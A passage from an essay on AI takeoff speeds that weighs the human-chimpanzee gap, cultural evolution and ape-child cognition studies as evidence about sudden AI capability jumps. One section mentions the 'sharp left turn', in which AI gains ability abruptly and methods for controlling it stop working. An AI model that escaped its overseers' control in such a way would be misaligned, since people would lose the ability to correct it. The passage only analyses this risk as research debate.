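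He has a stronger case for a more modest claim, that a step up in intelligence doesn't always require many times more computing power. Some people argue that it does, and that runaway growth in AI intelligence is therefore impossible. But the path from australopiths to humans didn't require a brain a hundred times larger, even with millions of years of better algorithms to run on it. Growth in brain size can't fully explain the change either. Organs can change size quickly under strong selection, so if enlarging an australopith brain fourfold were enough to make a human, evolution would probably have done it much sooner.

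Later prehistory supports Yudkowsky's argument less. Human brains have not grown since the Pleistocene, and he accepts that the reproductive benefits of better thinking, or the cognitive benefits of larger brains, may have levelled off. Difficult births might explain why heads stopped growing, but he doubts that this limit was strict, since the mothers of some people with unusually large heads survived. Communication uses about four fifths of the energy in the human cortex, and the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian told Scientific American that adding brain cells very likely brings diminishing returns. Those diminishing returns would limit gains from larger brains more than gains from better-designed ones, and an AI's designers could increase its size or improve its design.

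Natural selection favors traits that lead to more surviving descendants, but forecasters want to know what else greater intelligence would achieve. John von Neumann, one of the most productive mathematicians of the twentieth century, had one child. A further rise in ability might therefore do little for reproduction and a great deal for science. But this difference also weakens the evidence from the brain's earlier growth, because traits that helped our ancestors leave more descendants may not have helped them achieve anything else.

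### Culture as the reason brains grew

A more serious problem with the argument from brain size is that it assumes brains grew because they became more efficient, while the benefit of thinking otherwise stayed the same. On Henrich's account, the benefit of thinking rose as culture provided more to learn. He and his colleagues call this the cultural brain hypothesis, and Muthukrishna and colleagues tried to work it out precisely in a simulation.

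The simulation began with 50 groups of ten individuals, all with small brains and no knowledge. Larger brains raised the risk of death, and knowledge lowered it. Individuals could learn alone, with results that depended on their own brain size. They could also copy their parents and later other adults, but some knowledge was lost in copying. Those who knew more tended to have more offspring, and groups that knew more could support more members. Brain size and the tendency to copy were inherited and could mutate. The simulation ran for 200,000 generations, equivalent to five or six million years, under many different settings.

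In most settings the population went on learning mainly alone. In a narrow range of settings it ended up with large brains, heavy reliance on copying, and cumulative culture. The team counted culture as cumulative if an individual with an average brain had less than a 0.1 per cent chance of reaching the group's average knowledge alone. The transition required very accurate copying. If the population started out as copiers, it happened under many conditions once more than about 85 per cent of knowledge survived each act of copying. If the population started out learning alone, which is more realistic, the figure was close to 100 per cent. Knowledge also had to bring enough benefit in the environment to outweigh the drawbacks of a large brain.

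We can use the earlier model to see how this affects Yudkowsky's inference. Suppose culture multiplies the value of every unit of cognitive work by C. The best brain size becomes e^(s/(1−s)) × C^(1/(1−s)). When s = −1, greater efficiency on its own shrinks the brain. But if efficiency doubles and culture makes thinking 32 times as valuable, the best brain is four times as large. Brain growth is therefore compatible with steeply falling returns if culture raised the value of thinking fast enough.

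Brain size can also mislead in the other direction. In the simulations, brains shrank when copiers began to spread, because copiers could adopt others' discoveries without working them out themselves. Once most of the population copied, brains started growing again. Muthukrishna and colleagues suggest, cautiously, that something similar may help explain the recent shrinking of human brains.

A simulation can show that a mechanism would work, but not that it happened. The match with real animals is mixed. The correlation between brain size and group size was 0.72 among simulated species that relied mainly on social learning and 0.42 among those that learned mostly alone. Studies of real primates have found 0.48 to 0.61. Brain size and the length of the juvenile period had a correlation of only 0.17 among the simulated social learners, against 0.61 in primates, although the simulation and the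 primate data measure that period slightly differently. The model also reduces the brain to a single number and fixes in advance how accurately individuals copy, although copying accuracy presumably evolved too.

An arms race in social cunning could also explain such rapid and costly brain growth. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* (2021) names it as a leading theory, alongside cumulative culture. In an arms race, each individual needs a better brain because its rivals are getting better ones, so brains can grow for a very long time while the group as a whole achieves nothing new. The two theories may overlap. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* (2020) argues that culture could drive brain growth through any skill that is mentally demanding, hard to copy well and useful for reproduction, and social manoeuvring might be one such skill.

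None of this makes the cultural brain hypothesis a refutation of repeatable gains. It removes brain growth as independent evidence for them.

### Recent versions of the argument

Yudkowsky returned to the subject with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe intelligence as the work of predicting and steering the world, and generality as what sets humans apart from other animals. They also stress advantages that machines could have. Transistors switch far faster than neurons fire, and people can copy a trained AI, whereas every human expert takes decades to grow up and learn. These advantages would exist however much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees is due to cognition or to culture. But speed and copying increase the amount of work a mind can do, which doesn't show how much a better kind of thinking would add. Clara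 Collier, reviewing the book in the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that its case relies on a sudden leap in AI ability that it does little to defend.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom and Doom 1*, puts much more weight on the brain itself. The instructions for building it have to fit in the genome, which is fairly small, and not much evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Yet people with the same brain design invented farming, science, computers and rockets, none of which has a direct connection to life on the African savanna. He infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", probably a learning procedure that runs throughout the cortex. He points out that an ordinary person can learn to operate a new kind of remote-controlled robot in a few hours, without any change to the brain's design.

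Byrnes thinks large language models, AI systems trained mainly on human text, lack this core. He expects that somebody will eventually find it, and that the resulting AI would need about a thousandth of the computing power developers used to train language models in 2022. He thinks superintelligence would then arrive suddenly, without AI systems having to redesign themselves first.

Readers challenged several steps. One replied that farming is obviously connected to foraging, since hunter-gatherers had long burned land and encouraged useful plants. Another asked what Byrnes meant by saying that groups can build billion-dollar companies "from scratch", when they start with the knowledge and institutions of everyone who came before. A third argued that a brain is useless for science without years of teaching. Byrnes answered that children who hear no grammatical language will make one up, as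 deaf children in Nicaragua did when they created a sign language. This is impressive evidence of what young brains can do, but the children created the language together, after schools had brought them into contact, so it also fits the view that brains achieve little in isolation.

In another exchange, a commenter argued that the brain probably contains many separate innovations, perhaps twenty, because evolution works by small changes that are each useful at the time. If engineers had to discover these innovations one by one, each would make AI somewhat better, and takeoff would be more gradual. Byrnes replied that a partial copy of the brain's design wouldn't do anything impressive, so the world would notice only when the work was nearly complete.

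The brain's history looks like a series of repeatable gains if the commenter is right, whereas on Byrnes's view the core of intelligence is itself a one-time gain, though one that AI has yet to make. His argument also doesn't explain why chimpanzees haven't achieved what humans have. The less evolution there was between them and us, the more likely it is that they have most of the same core, in which case something else must explain the difference. It could be the larger human brain, some small change in its wiring, or culture.

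## The case that human evolution says little about AI

Some writers think forecasters don't need to settle whether brain size, wiring or culture set humans apart from chimpanzees. They argue that, whatever the cause, human ability took off abruptly because of how natural selection works, and that AI developers work differently. The best-known version of this argument is in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

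Christiano expects AI to improve gradually, mainly because a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so somebody usually builds it first. If the slightly worse AI is almost as useful, it will already be transforming the world when the better one arrives. The human-chimpanzee gap looks like a counterexample, because a chimpanzee's brain resembles a slightly worse human brain, but chimpanzees have developed nothing close to human technology.

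### What natural selection favoured

Natural selection favours whatever helps an animal leave descendants, and for a chimpanzee that has little to do with making technology, doing science or passing on knowledge. The abilities that help a chimpanzee leave descendants must overlap somewhat with the ones needed for these activities, or humans would never have evolved. But Christiano argues that where selection has done little to improve an ability, a simple change might improve it enormously. If circumstances change so that the ability starts to affect how many descendants an animal leaves, selection for it can suddenly become strong.

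He gives two reasons why such a valuable ability could have stayed undeveloped for so long. First, a benefit to an animal's distant descendants cannot make a trait spread now. Second, selection acts on individuals, who barely benefit from passing on what they know, even if their group benefits a great deal.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, compared this to learning physics. A physicist picks up a lot of mathematics along the way, so when a research problem calls for abstract algebra, they learn it much faster than a beginner would. Their ability in algebra jumps suddenly, while their ability in physics rises steadily. On Christiano's view, human technological ability rose suddenly in the same way as the physicist's ability in algebra.

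AI developers want their systems to be useful from the beginning. Christiano argues that technologies usually improve steadily in the ways people are trying to improve them, and that sudden changes come in features nobody was working on. An AI with roughly a chimpanzee's level of ability would therefore be much more useful than a chimpanzee, because its developers would have designed it to be useful.

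Carl Shulman suggested why selection for intelligence may be weak in many animals. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, he cites claims that the correlation between IQ and success at work is 0.6 or more for scientists and doctors but closer to 0.2 for simple, repetitive manual jobs. Intelligence presumably matters even less to an animal that has no hands or spends its days grazing, and he guesses that the correlation might be 0.1 for orcas or elephants. This argument explains the lack of advanced technology among whales better than among chimpanzees, which have hands.

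### Could developers miss something too?

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo divides Christiano's argument into two claims. The first is that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, which Ngo thinks is 50 per cent likely. The second is that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems, which he thinks is 30 per cent likely. He calls both numbers very rough.

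For the claim about animals, Ngo asks why no other species has advanced cultural skills (language, imitation and teaching). Chimpanzees have fairly good memories and social skills, and parrots can form words, but neither has even a simple language. He considers three explanations and estimates how likely each is to be the most important.

| Why other species lack advanced cultural skills | Ngo's estimate | What it suggests about AI |
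|---|---|---|
| The skills are not very useful without near-human thinking and social skills | 40% | Progress could be abrupt |
| Natural selection did not directly favour the skills | 45% | Christiano is right about evolution |
| The skills are too complex to evolve without near-human thinking and social skills | 15% | Progress could be abrupt |

For the first explanation, he cites work by Lewis and Laland on how the value of culture depends on accurate copying. If each copy of a skill has a 90 per cent chance of being correct, the first bad copy comes on average at the tenth attempt. At 95 per cent it comes at the twentieth, and at 99 per cent at the hundredth. A small improvement in memory or attention could then make culture far more useful, even if there had been selection for culture all along.

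The explanation that favours Christiano is that culture requires more than one individual. A speaker needs a listener, the listener has to trust the speaker, and the speaker may get nothing in return. But animals have evolved other helpful behaviour despite such obstacles, often first among relatives, and Laland thinks language began that way too. Ngo finds it hard to see why chimpanzees would evolve altruism but not an early form of culture, if culture would have helped them even more. He still rates this explanation highest, because he can imagine breeders producing chimpanzees with useful cultural skills in a few thousand years.

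The complexity of cultural skills is harder to judge. Human infants learn language very easily, but evolution may have had to select for general thinking for a long time before they could. If so, AI developers might also find some important skills very hard to add until others are in place, and easy after that.

Ngo is more doubtful that developers will keep finding the simple, powerful changes. AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969. Ngo also doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could do for a chimpanzee. Researchers have the human example to copy, but they still understand little about why human intelligence works.

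Sudden jumps are rare in the history of other technologies, which supports Christiano. Ngo replies that AI is unusual because people don't design most of it directly. They set up a training process that adjusts a neural network automatically, and they understand little of the result, so they could easily miss an important idea. Meanwhile, available computing power keeps growing. If a new idea helps more when there is more computing power, finding it late makes the jump bigger. Suppose performance rises with the square root of computing power, and an idea raises the exponent from 0.5 to 0.6. The idea would improve performance about fourfold if researchers found it when they had a million units of computing power, and about sixteenfold if they had a trillion.

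Developers may also be unable to train for exactly what they want. They might train an AI on tasks that are easy to measure and hope that broader skills follow, as happened with GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. Those skills could then appear as abruptly as technology did in human evolution. But Ngo grants that an incomplete AI can still be useful because people can fill in for its missing abilities, whereas an animal with a serious weakness may die.

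The commenter who described the physicist thought Ngo had misunderstood the argument. Christiano's point is that natural selection wasn't selecting for technology at all, not that it was bad at producing it. Even if developers were as slow to find good ideas as natural selection, they would make steady progress as long as they judged AI by its usefulness. This is a good reply to the example of neural networks, since the researchers who dismissed them still wanted better AI. It is less convincing where training rewards something other than what developers want, because that is close to what Christiano describes in evolution.

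Ngo proposed a thought experiment in which people breed monkeys for many generations, always choosing those that seem to have made the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Christiano expected the monkeys to advance much more steadily than human ancestors did, and the commenter agreed. Ngo still leaned slightly towards expecting a jump.

Readers also disagreed about what Ngo's numbers imply. If the two claims are independent, the chance that both are true is only 15 per cent, so one reader asked why Ngo wasn't about 85 per cent confident that Christiano was wrong. Ngo, who had moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, explained that the further he went into the details, the less sure he was that they were arguing about the right thing. Another reader thought the claim about chimpanzees might even count against Christiano, because if a simple change could transform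 a chimpanzee, one might also transform an AI.

### Yudkowsky's reply

In September 2021 Yudkowsky answered Christiano's essay point by point in an online chat, and the two then argued directly. Yudkowsky accepted part of the argument. Neither humans nor chimpanzees evolved to be generally useful, so he agreed that AI might become general along a somewhat different path if developers aimed for that.

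But he thought we can still learn something from the human case about minds, whatever process produces them. Like Byrnes, he stressed that little evolution separates humans from a chimpanzee-like ancestor, yet humans can do things their ancestors never needed to do, such as building nuclear plants. He concluded that some small changes to a mind's design must bring very wide gains, and that AI researchers might find one.

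This inference is weaker if culture accounts for most of what humans can do. The genetic changes might then have made humans only somewhat better at learning from one another, and their wide range of abilities might have come later from what they learned. Yudkowsky could still say that a small change eventually had enormous effects, but those effects would have required thousands of generations of accumulated knowledge.

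Yudkowsky also accused Christiano of arguing from ignorance, by showing that AI might differ from evolution and then assuming, without good reason, that its progress would be smooth. He pointed out that the Wright brothers had no earlier aeroplane that flew a fifth as fast, and that a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with nearly all of its ideas had a tenth as many transactions.

Christiano replied that big jumps are easier in areas where people have invested little. One of Yudkowsky's main examples was AlphaGo, the AI company DeepMind's program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. Christiano thought it jumped ahead because a large laboratory had entered a field where a single programmer could previously lead. He expected that by the time AI could transform the world, companies would have spent enough on it to have already found the easy improvements. Yudkowsky answered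 that the money might go to the wrong part of the field. People were spending heavily on transport when the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, but hardly any of that money went to machines like theirs.

Smooth progress can still become very fast, as it does in Christiano's own forecast. He imagined AI doubling the speed of the whole field of AI research, doubling it again perhaps six months later, and again three months after that. If the intervals kept halving, any number of further doublings would fit within a year. Something would presumably interrupt the process before the year was up.

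Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a bet that would settle their disagreement. Christiano predicted that AI would become steadily more useful in many industries. Yudkowsky thought regulation and slow adoption might keep AI's economic effects small until a sudden leap, but his view also allowed for years of steady commercial growth first. Such growth would be some evidence for Christiano without refuting Yudkowsky. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to the blogger Scott Alexander in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

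### Learning that died with the learner

The AI researcher Quintin Pope offers a different explanation for why humans advanced so suddenly. Until humans had culture, he argues, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Some AI safety researchers often cite human evolution as a precedent for the "sharp left turn" they expect, in which AI suddenly gains ability in many fields at once and the methods for controlling it stop working.

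Pope illustrates the waste with a calculation. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a generation, while natural selection changes the genes slightly once. If culture preserves even one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, it passes on the equivalent of more than 100,000 adjustments. Pope concludes that culture can advance about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. This estimate depends on one adjustment in a brain being worth about as much as a generation of natural selection. Nobody has measured this, though Pope suspects the adjustment is worth more.

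AI developers don't waste learning on that scale. They put most of their computing power into training one large model, instead of training millions of small ones and throwing them away. They usually train each new model from scratch, but Pope points out that each uses far more computing power than the last. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would use only about a ninth as much as the newest one. Even if developers could reuse all of that earlier work, they would gain far less than humans gained from culture.

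Pope's essay won first prize in a contest held by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, replied in *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* that Pope had the biology wrong. Animals pass on more than their genes in many ways. Their young imitate them, inherit useful microbes and grow up in surroundings that earlier generations have changed, such as by building beaver dams. Monkeys have mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it. These make up about a tenth of the neurons in two areas of the monkey brain. Kulveit asks why monkeys hadn't made more use of copying if it was so valuable and they already had the equipment for it.

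He suggests that human ancestors already passed on as much as was worthwhile, until something, perhaps culture itself, made it worth passing on more. Once each person who had a practice passed it on to more than one other person, on average, the practice could spread and change from brain to brain, and the most successful versions would survive. This amounts to a second kind of evolution, much faster than genetic evolution, which could produce advantages such as the use of fire or symbolic language.

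Kulveit illustrates the difference with a magic spell. Suppose that repeating one exact string of 128 bits gives an ancestor a 50 per cent reproductive advantage. The string holds about as much information as 16 typed characters, so any animal that can copy a short sequence of sounds can learn it. But some animal must first find it among more than 300 trillion trillion trillion possible strings. If culture began like this, animals could already pass on learning but had not yet found the thing worth passing on, and finding it could have led to very rapid change.

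One reader objected that without symbolic language, none of the channels Kulveit lists can carry much general knowledge about the world. That seems fair. A beaver's dam benefits its young but contains no instructions for building a better one, and monkeys are not especially good imitators despite their mirror neurons. Kulveit answered that symbolic language is the kind of invention that might arrive suddenly.

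Nobody knows whether the start of culture resembled the spell. Kulveit claims only that, without knowing, we can't rule out something similar in AI. Today's humans are weak evidence about how culture started, because genes and culture have been changing together for around ten thousand generations. Chihuahuas are much tamer than wolves, but this doesn't mean that people first domesticated unusually tame chihuahuas. Similarly, humans may have become good at absorbing culture after culture began. Kulveit is also sceptical of people who draw strong opposite conclusions from evolution.

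He also doubts that AI training is as efficient as Pope suggests. If someone explained a new idea to GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and then opened a new chat, the idea would not carry over, whereas a person would usually remember it.

### Starting with human culture

Human ancestors had to overcome Henrich's startup problem before their skills for learning from others and their stock of knowledge could increase together. A post on LessWrong argues that AI is unlikely to repeat the sudden change that followed, because language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing from the start. Training rewards them at every stage for making better use of it, and the amount of human knowledge changes fairly little while they improve. Their ability to use that knowledge might still jump, but according to the post this is unlikely because their performance has improved steadily.

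The argument applies only while humans produce most of the knowledge. Once AI systems produce a large share of it, they could build on one another's discoveries, and their skills and knowledge could again increase together. Unlike human ancestors, they would not start from nothing, so the change might be less sudden. But most people arguing about takeoff worry about self-improving AI, and we can infer little from the head start about how quickly it would progress.

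### How fast and how far

"Fast" and "slow" are confusing terms in this debate because people define them differently. AI Impacts, a research group, reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries and a fast one as lasting minutes to days. Christiano calls takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, whereas at 3.5 per cent it takes about twenty years.

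In *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, Alexander compares gradual AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, where points a millimetre apart are at almost the same height but skiing down would still be dangerous. He was discussing a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which predicted that AI would go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and would become significantly superhuman within another year.

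Christiano's argument, Ngo's criticisms and the dispute between Pope and Kulveit are all about how quickly or abruptly AI will improve. None of them gives a reason to think AI will stop improving near the human level. Christiano expects AI to become incredibly powerful, and Pope thinks a fast takeoff could still happen if AI systems do AI research or gather their own training data. The head start that human writing gives language models also mainly affects the speed of progress. It would limit AI only if an AI could never go beyond what it learned from people, though people often go beyond what others taught them.

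If small changes can bring wide gains, as Yudkowsky claims, AI could improve suddenly. It could also go much further if more such changes are possible above the human level. The human case shows that at least one such change was possible, but it doesn't show that there are others.

Christiano's argument does affect how difficult we should expect further gains to be. If human ancestors gained so much so easily because evolution had hardly selected for the relevant abilities, AI developers may find their next improvements harder, since they have been working on usefulness all along. Harder improvements could still add up to a great deal. An AI that doubled in ability every month but stopped at four times the human level would take two months to get there from the human level. An AI that doubled every ten years and never stopped would take twenty years to reach that level, but would then pass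 it.

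## How apes and children compare on the same tests

If the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes mainly from sharing knowledge, a single human who has learned little from others should be only modestly better at solving problems than a single ape. That human should be far better if the gap comes mainly from better cognition. Adults have spent years learning from their culture, so psychologists compare apes with small children, although even toddlers have heard people talk since birth.

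### One set of tests for three species

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half on the same 16 tasks. The chimpanzees lived in African sanctuaries and averaged ten years old. The orangutans lived at a care centre in Indonesia and averaged six. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward after it moved. The other six were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution.

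The team compared two hypotheses. One is that humans simply have more general intelligence, in which case children should outperform apes by about the same margin on every task. The other, the "cultural intelligence hypothesis", is that humans evolved special skills for communicating with and learning from others, and that children use these skills to acquire most of their other abilities. If so, there should be an age at which children only match apes on physical tasks but are already well ahead on social ones.

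| Share of correct answers | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Cause and effect | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning by watching | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding what others see and intend | 65% | 40% | 36% |

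The results fit the cultural hypothesis well, but the tie on physical tasks is less exact than it looks. Children beat chimpanzees on three of the four tasks about cause and effect. For example, they were better at finding hidden food by the noise it made (85 per cent against 61). They did much worse on the fourth, pulling in a reward with a stick (23 per cent against 74), but each child had only one try at it. Without the stick task, the children would lead by about 80 per cent to 63 on cause and effect, and by about five points on physical tasks overall. Herrmann and colleagues noticed the children's lead on cause and effect, and allowed that humans might be distinctive in understanding hidden causes of all kinds, including other people's thoughts.

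The children's social lead also depends heavily on three trials of learning by watching, which account for about two thirds of it. Without those trials, the lead shrinks from 38 points to 20, which is still far more than five points.

The children's age makes the tie harder to interpret. Newborns do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks and adults do better, so children must draw level at some age. Their large lead on social tasks at that age is more informative. Apes also grow up faster. The cognitive scientist Jessica Cantlon told Nautilus that a one-year-old monkey is as good as a three-year-old child at a simple number task, such as picking the cup with more food. A child of two and a half still has most of its mental growth to come, some from a maturing brain and some from teaching, and testing children at only one age can't separate the two.

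### Were the apes at a disadvantage?

In *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes*, de Waal and three other primatologists (2008) objected that the apes were tested alone, confined and facing a member of another species. The children heard spoken instructions and sat on or next to a parent, who might have given them unintended hints. The critics thought these differences would matter most on the social tasks, and they cited experiments in which apes learned readily from familiar apes.

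In their reply, Herrmann and colleagues argued that most of these complaints apply equally to the physical tasks, where the chimpanzees did as well as the children. They said only one complaint, the use of human testers, could explain why the apes did badly only on the social tasks. But the one study they knew of that had compared human and ape demonstrators found no difference. They had also measured how readily each subject approached strangers and new objects, and the children were shyer than the apes.

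In their reply, Herrmann and colleagues also qualified the most striking number in the table. They said that children more often follow a demonstrator's exact method, whereas apes often prefer to solve a problem in their own way. They did not claim that apes can't learn from others, and an ape that scored badly may still have learned something by watching. But faithful transmission requires exact copying, so even a difference in preference could have large effects over many generations.

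Upbringing is harder to rule out. In *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) criticize researchers for claiming human superiority after comparing Western children with captive apes that had little experience of Western ways of interacting. Such a comparison mixes the effects of species and upbringing. Herrmann and colleagues note that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones. Dogs evolved alongside people and have built up no culture of their own, so a high score on tasks set by humans may partly measure how well an animal gets along with humans.

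The tests may also be too easy to reveal some important differences. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* reports that monkeys did about as well as apes on the same tasks, and *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* makes a similar claim for a bird. If the tasks barely separate macaques from chimpanzees, a tie between chimpanzees and children on the physical tasks is weak evidence that they think equally well about the physical world.

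### The chimpanzee who remembered numbers

In a comment on *How Smart Are Humans?*, the post's author argues that animals beat people at some general mental tasks, and gives chimpanzees' short-term memory as the example. The best-known evidence comes from Kyoto University, where Inoue and Matsuzawa (2007, *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*) taught three chimpanzee mothers and their young to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. They then tested the best-performing mother, Ai, her son Ayumu and nine university students on a harder version. Five numerals appeared briefly before white squares covered them, and the subject had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. Guessing would succeed about once in 120 tries.

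When the numerals stayed visible for 650 milliseconds, Ayumu and the students both got about 80 per cent right, according to Science News Explores' *Primate memory showdown*. At 210 milliseconds, too short to look around the screen, the students fell to about 40 per cent while Ayumu stayed near 80. Ai did worse than the average student.

But Ayumu had practised far more than the students. He had worked with numerals since he was four, while each student did a single session of 50 trials. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, let two people practise the task, and both reached Ayumu's level. Two students in a later experiment did considerably better than Ayumu. A sample of two shows that humans can match this chimpanzee, but it is too small to show how the two species compare on average.

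Ayumu may have had an unusually detailed mental snapshot of the screen, as Inoue and Matsuzawa suggest. Holding several things in mind while working with them might be a different skill, one that uses working memory. Read, Manrique and Walker (2022), in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, estimate that chimpanzees' working memory holds about two items, give or take one, compared with the usual figure of seven, give or take two, for human adults. They conclude that chimpanzees perform about as well as children of four or five.

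These figures are rough. Read first inferred the chimpanzee number from how well chimpanzees crack nuts, and the human number depends on memory strategies, without which people may manage only about four items. Taking the middle of each range, the human advantage could therefore be from twofold to three-and-a-half-fold. Other researchers think it is smaller still (for example, *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own*, in The Conversation).

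### Longer solutions and relations between relations

Tasks with more steps seem to separate children from apes more clearly. In a 2012 study, Lewis Dean and colleagues gave chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys and children aged three or four a puzzle box with solutions of one, two or three stages. Some chimpanzees and capuchins could learn the one- and two-stage solutions from others, according to Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*. Only the children copied the three-stage solution.

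Defenders of the cultural view can say that the children succeeded because they were better at learning from others. Cantlon and Piantadosi think they succeeded because they could remember more, which a longer sequence requires. Learning by watching is especially demanding, they add, because the learner has to keep up with someone else's pace. The puzzle box results fit both explanations, because longer solutions were also harder to learn from others. Children of that age can also talk, and a child who hears "now turn the dial" has less to remember.

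In *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli proposed a deeper difference. They argued that many animals notice when two things are alike, but only humans reason about relations between relations. For example, a dog is to a doghouse as a bird is to a birdhouse, although dogs don't look like birds. In a simple test of this ability, the subject sees two identical cups and has to choose a pair of identical shoes over a pair that don't match. The cups and the identical shoes have only one thing in common, which is that each pair matches.

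If Penn and colleagues are right, a human can do something that no chimpanzee can, whatever each has learned. But Cantlon and Piantadosi report that children under five often fail such tests too, and that chimpanzees can pass after people teach them a token meaning "same". Crows and monkeys have passed simple versions. The token may help because it turns a comparison of four objects into a comparison of two tokens. Since the token came from human teachers, a small piece of human culture improved what an ape could do in this case, with no change in its brain.

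### How a little more memory could matter a lot

Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that greater "information capacity", rather than any one special skill, made humans different. By this they mean that human brains can store more information, and pass more of it between systems such as memory, attention and learning, in a given time. This would improve social learning, tool use and language together. Their account differs from the cultural one in treating humans' talent for learning from others as a result of a general improvement. They accept that culture may explain why such a capacity evolved.

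Learning speed is some of the best evidence for a general difference in learning between humans and other primates. In one kind of test, the subject sees three objects and has to learn that food is under the odd one out. Chimpanzees needed 2,208 trials to get 90 per cent right and monkeys needed 3,508. Children aged three to five needed 203 on average, and six-year-olds needed 96. No species is likely to have evolved a special skill for picking the odd object out, so this looks like a general difference. People also do better at remembering sequences. When the task was to tell sequences apart, people reached 90 per cent in 30 trials and macaques in 400. When people and baboons had to repeat a series of positions, people did better than chance with up to six, while baboons consistently did so only with three or four.

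One weakness of these comparisons is that the children could talk. A child who silently says "the different one" already has the rule in words, so some of the elevenfold difference between young children and chimpanzees might come from language.

The more original part of the theory explains how a modest rise in capacity could produce abilities that seem entirely new. For example, a learner who sees the letters A and B alternating can memorise the letters or remember a rule, such as "repeat AB three times". If each letter and each part of the rule takes one unit of memory, the rule takes four units, one each for A, B, the instruction to repeat and the number of repeats.

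| Letters the learner can hold | Memory needed for the letters | Memory needed for the rule | Saving from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 2 | 4 | none |
| ABAB | 4 | 4 | none |
| ABABAB | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| AB ten times | 20 | 4 | 16 |

In an example with invented numbers, a learner who can hold only four letters gains nothing by learning the rule behind them instead of memorising them. With room for six, the rule becomes worth learning, so increasing capacity by half lets the learner predict sequences of any length. Cantlon and Piantadosi used a computer model to compare every possible sequence with the shortest program that would produce it. Until the model could hold more than four or five items, there was generally no program shorter than the sequence itself, so even a perfect learner would have found no pattern.

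Relations between relations give a similar result. Comparing one pair of things with another requires holding four things in mind at once. Three items can't form two separate pairs, but four can do so in three ways, and seven in 105. If chimpanzees can hold at most three items and people can hold seven, as Read and colleagues' figures suggest, a few extra items could make the difference between no analogies and a great many. Tokens and words help because they let one item stand for several.

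Cantlon and Piantadosi also cite theorems from computer science. One implies that a computer whose memory grows too slowly as its input gets longer can't check whether a row of A's is followed by an equal number of B's. Another is that computers with sufficiently more memory relative to the length of their input can solve problems that those with less cannot. But both theorems are about inputs that get longer without limit, and every brain has a fixed size, so they can't establish a sharp division between apes and humans. The calculation with short sequences is closer to what animals face.

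This theory doesn't clearly favor either view of the human-chimpanzee gap. Becoming able to hold four items in mind would be a one-time gain. But people have limits too, and most struggle with a sentence like "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed." A mind with more capacity would presumably see patterns too long or complicated for any human to notice unaided. We don't know how many of those patterns would be useful, or how many people already find with the help of writing and computers.

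The theory also doesn't easily explain the results from Herrmann and colleagues. If children have more capacity than apes in general, they should have done better on both the social and the physical tasks, but they did only about as well as the apes on the physical ones. Following someone's gaze doesn't obviously require holding more in mind than following a reward from place to place. Cantlon and Piantadosi could answer that the apes were much nearer to adulthood, and that the large rise in children's capacity comes between three and five. That would explain the tie on the physical tasks, but not why the children already did better on the social ones at two and a half.

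### Apes with symbols and people without language

Another way to isolate the effect of accumulated knowledge is to give an ape more of it. The bonobo Kanzi grew up among people who spoke to him and taught him to use a keyboard of symbols. Researchers compared him with a two-year-old girl who had learned to use the same kind of keyboard, giving both spoken requests they had not heard before. Kanzi could carry out instructions such as putting a ball on some pine needles. He also used word order to tell a request to put water in the Coke from one to put Coke in the water.

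Kanzi had more trouble with requests that joined two objects, such as a request to give Kelly the peas and the sweet potatoes. He also produced much less language than he understood. Over nine months, the girl's utterances grew from an average of 1.91 meaningful units (words or parts of words, such as plural endings) to 3.19, while Kanzi's stayed at about 1.15. Other apes with more than four years of language training have averaged about 1.6 words per utterance. Children reach three or four words by age three.

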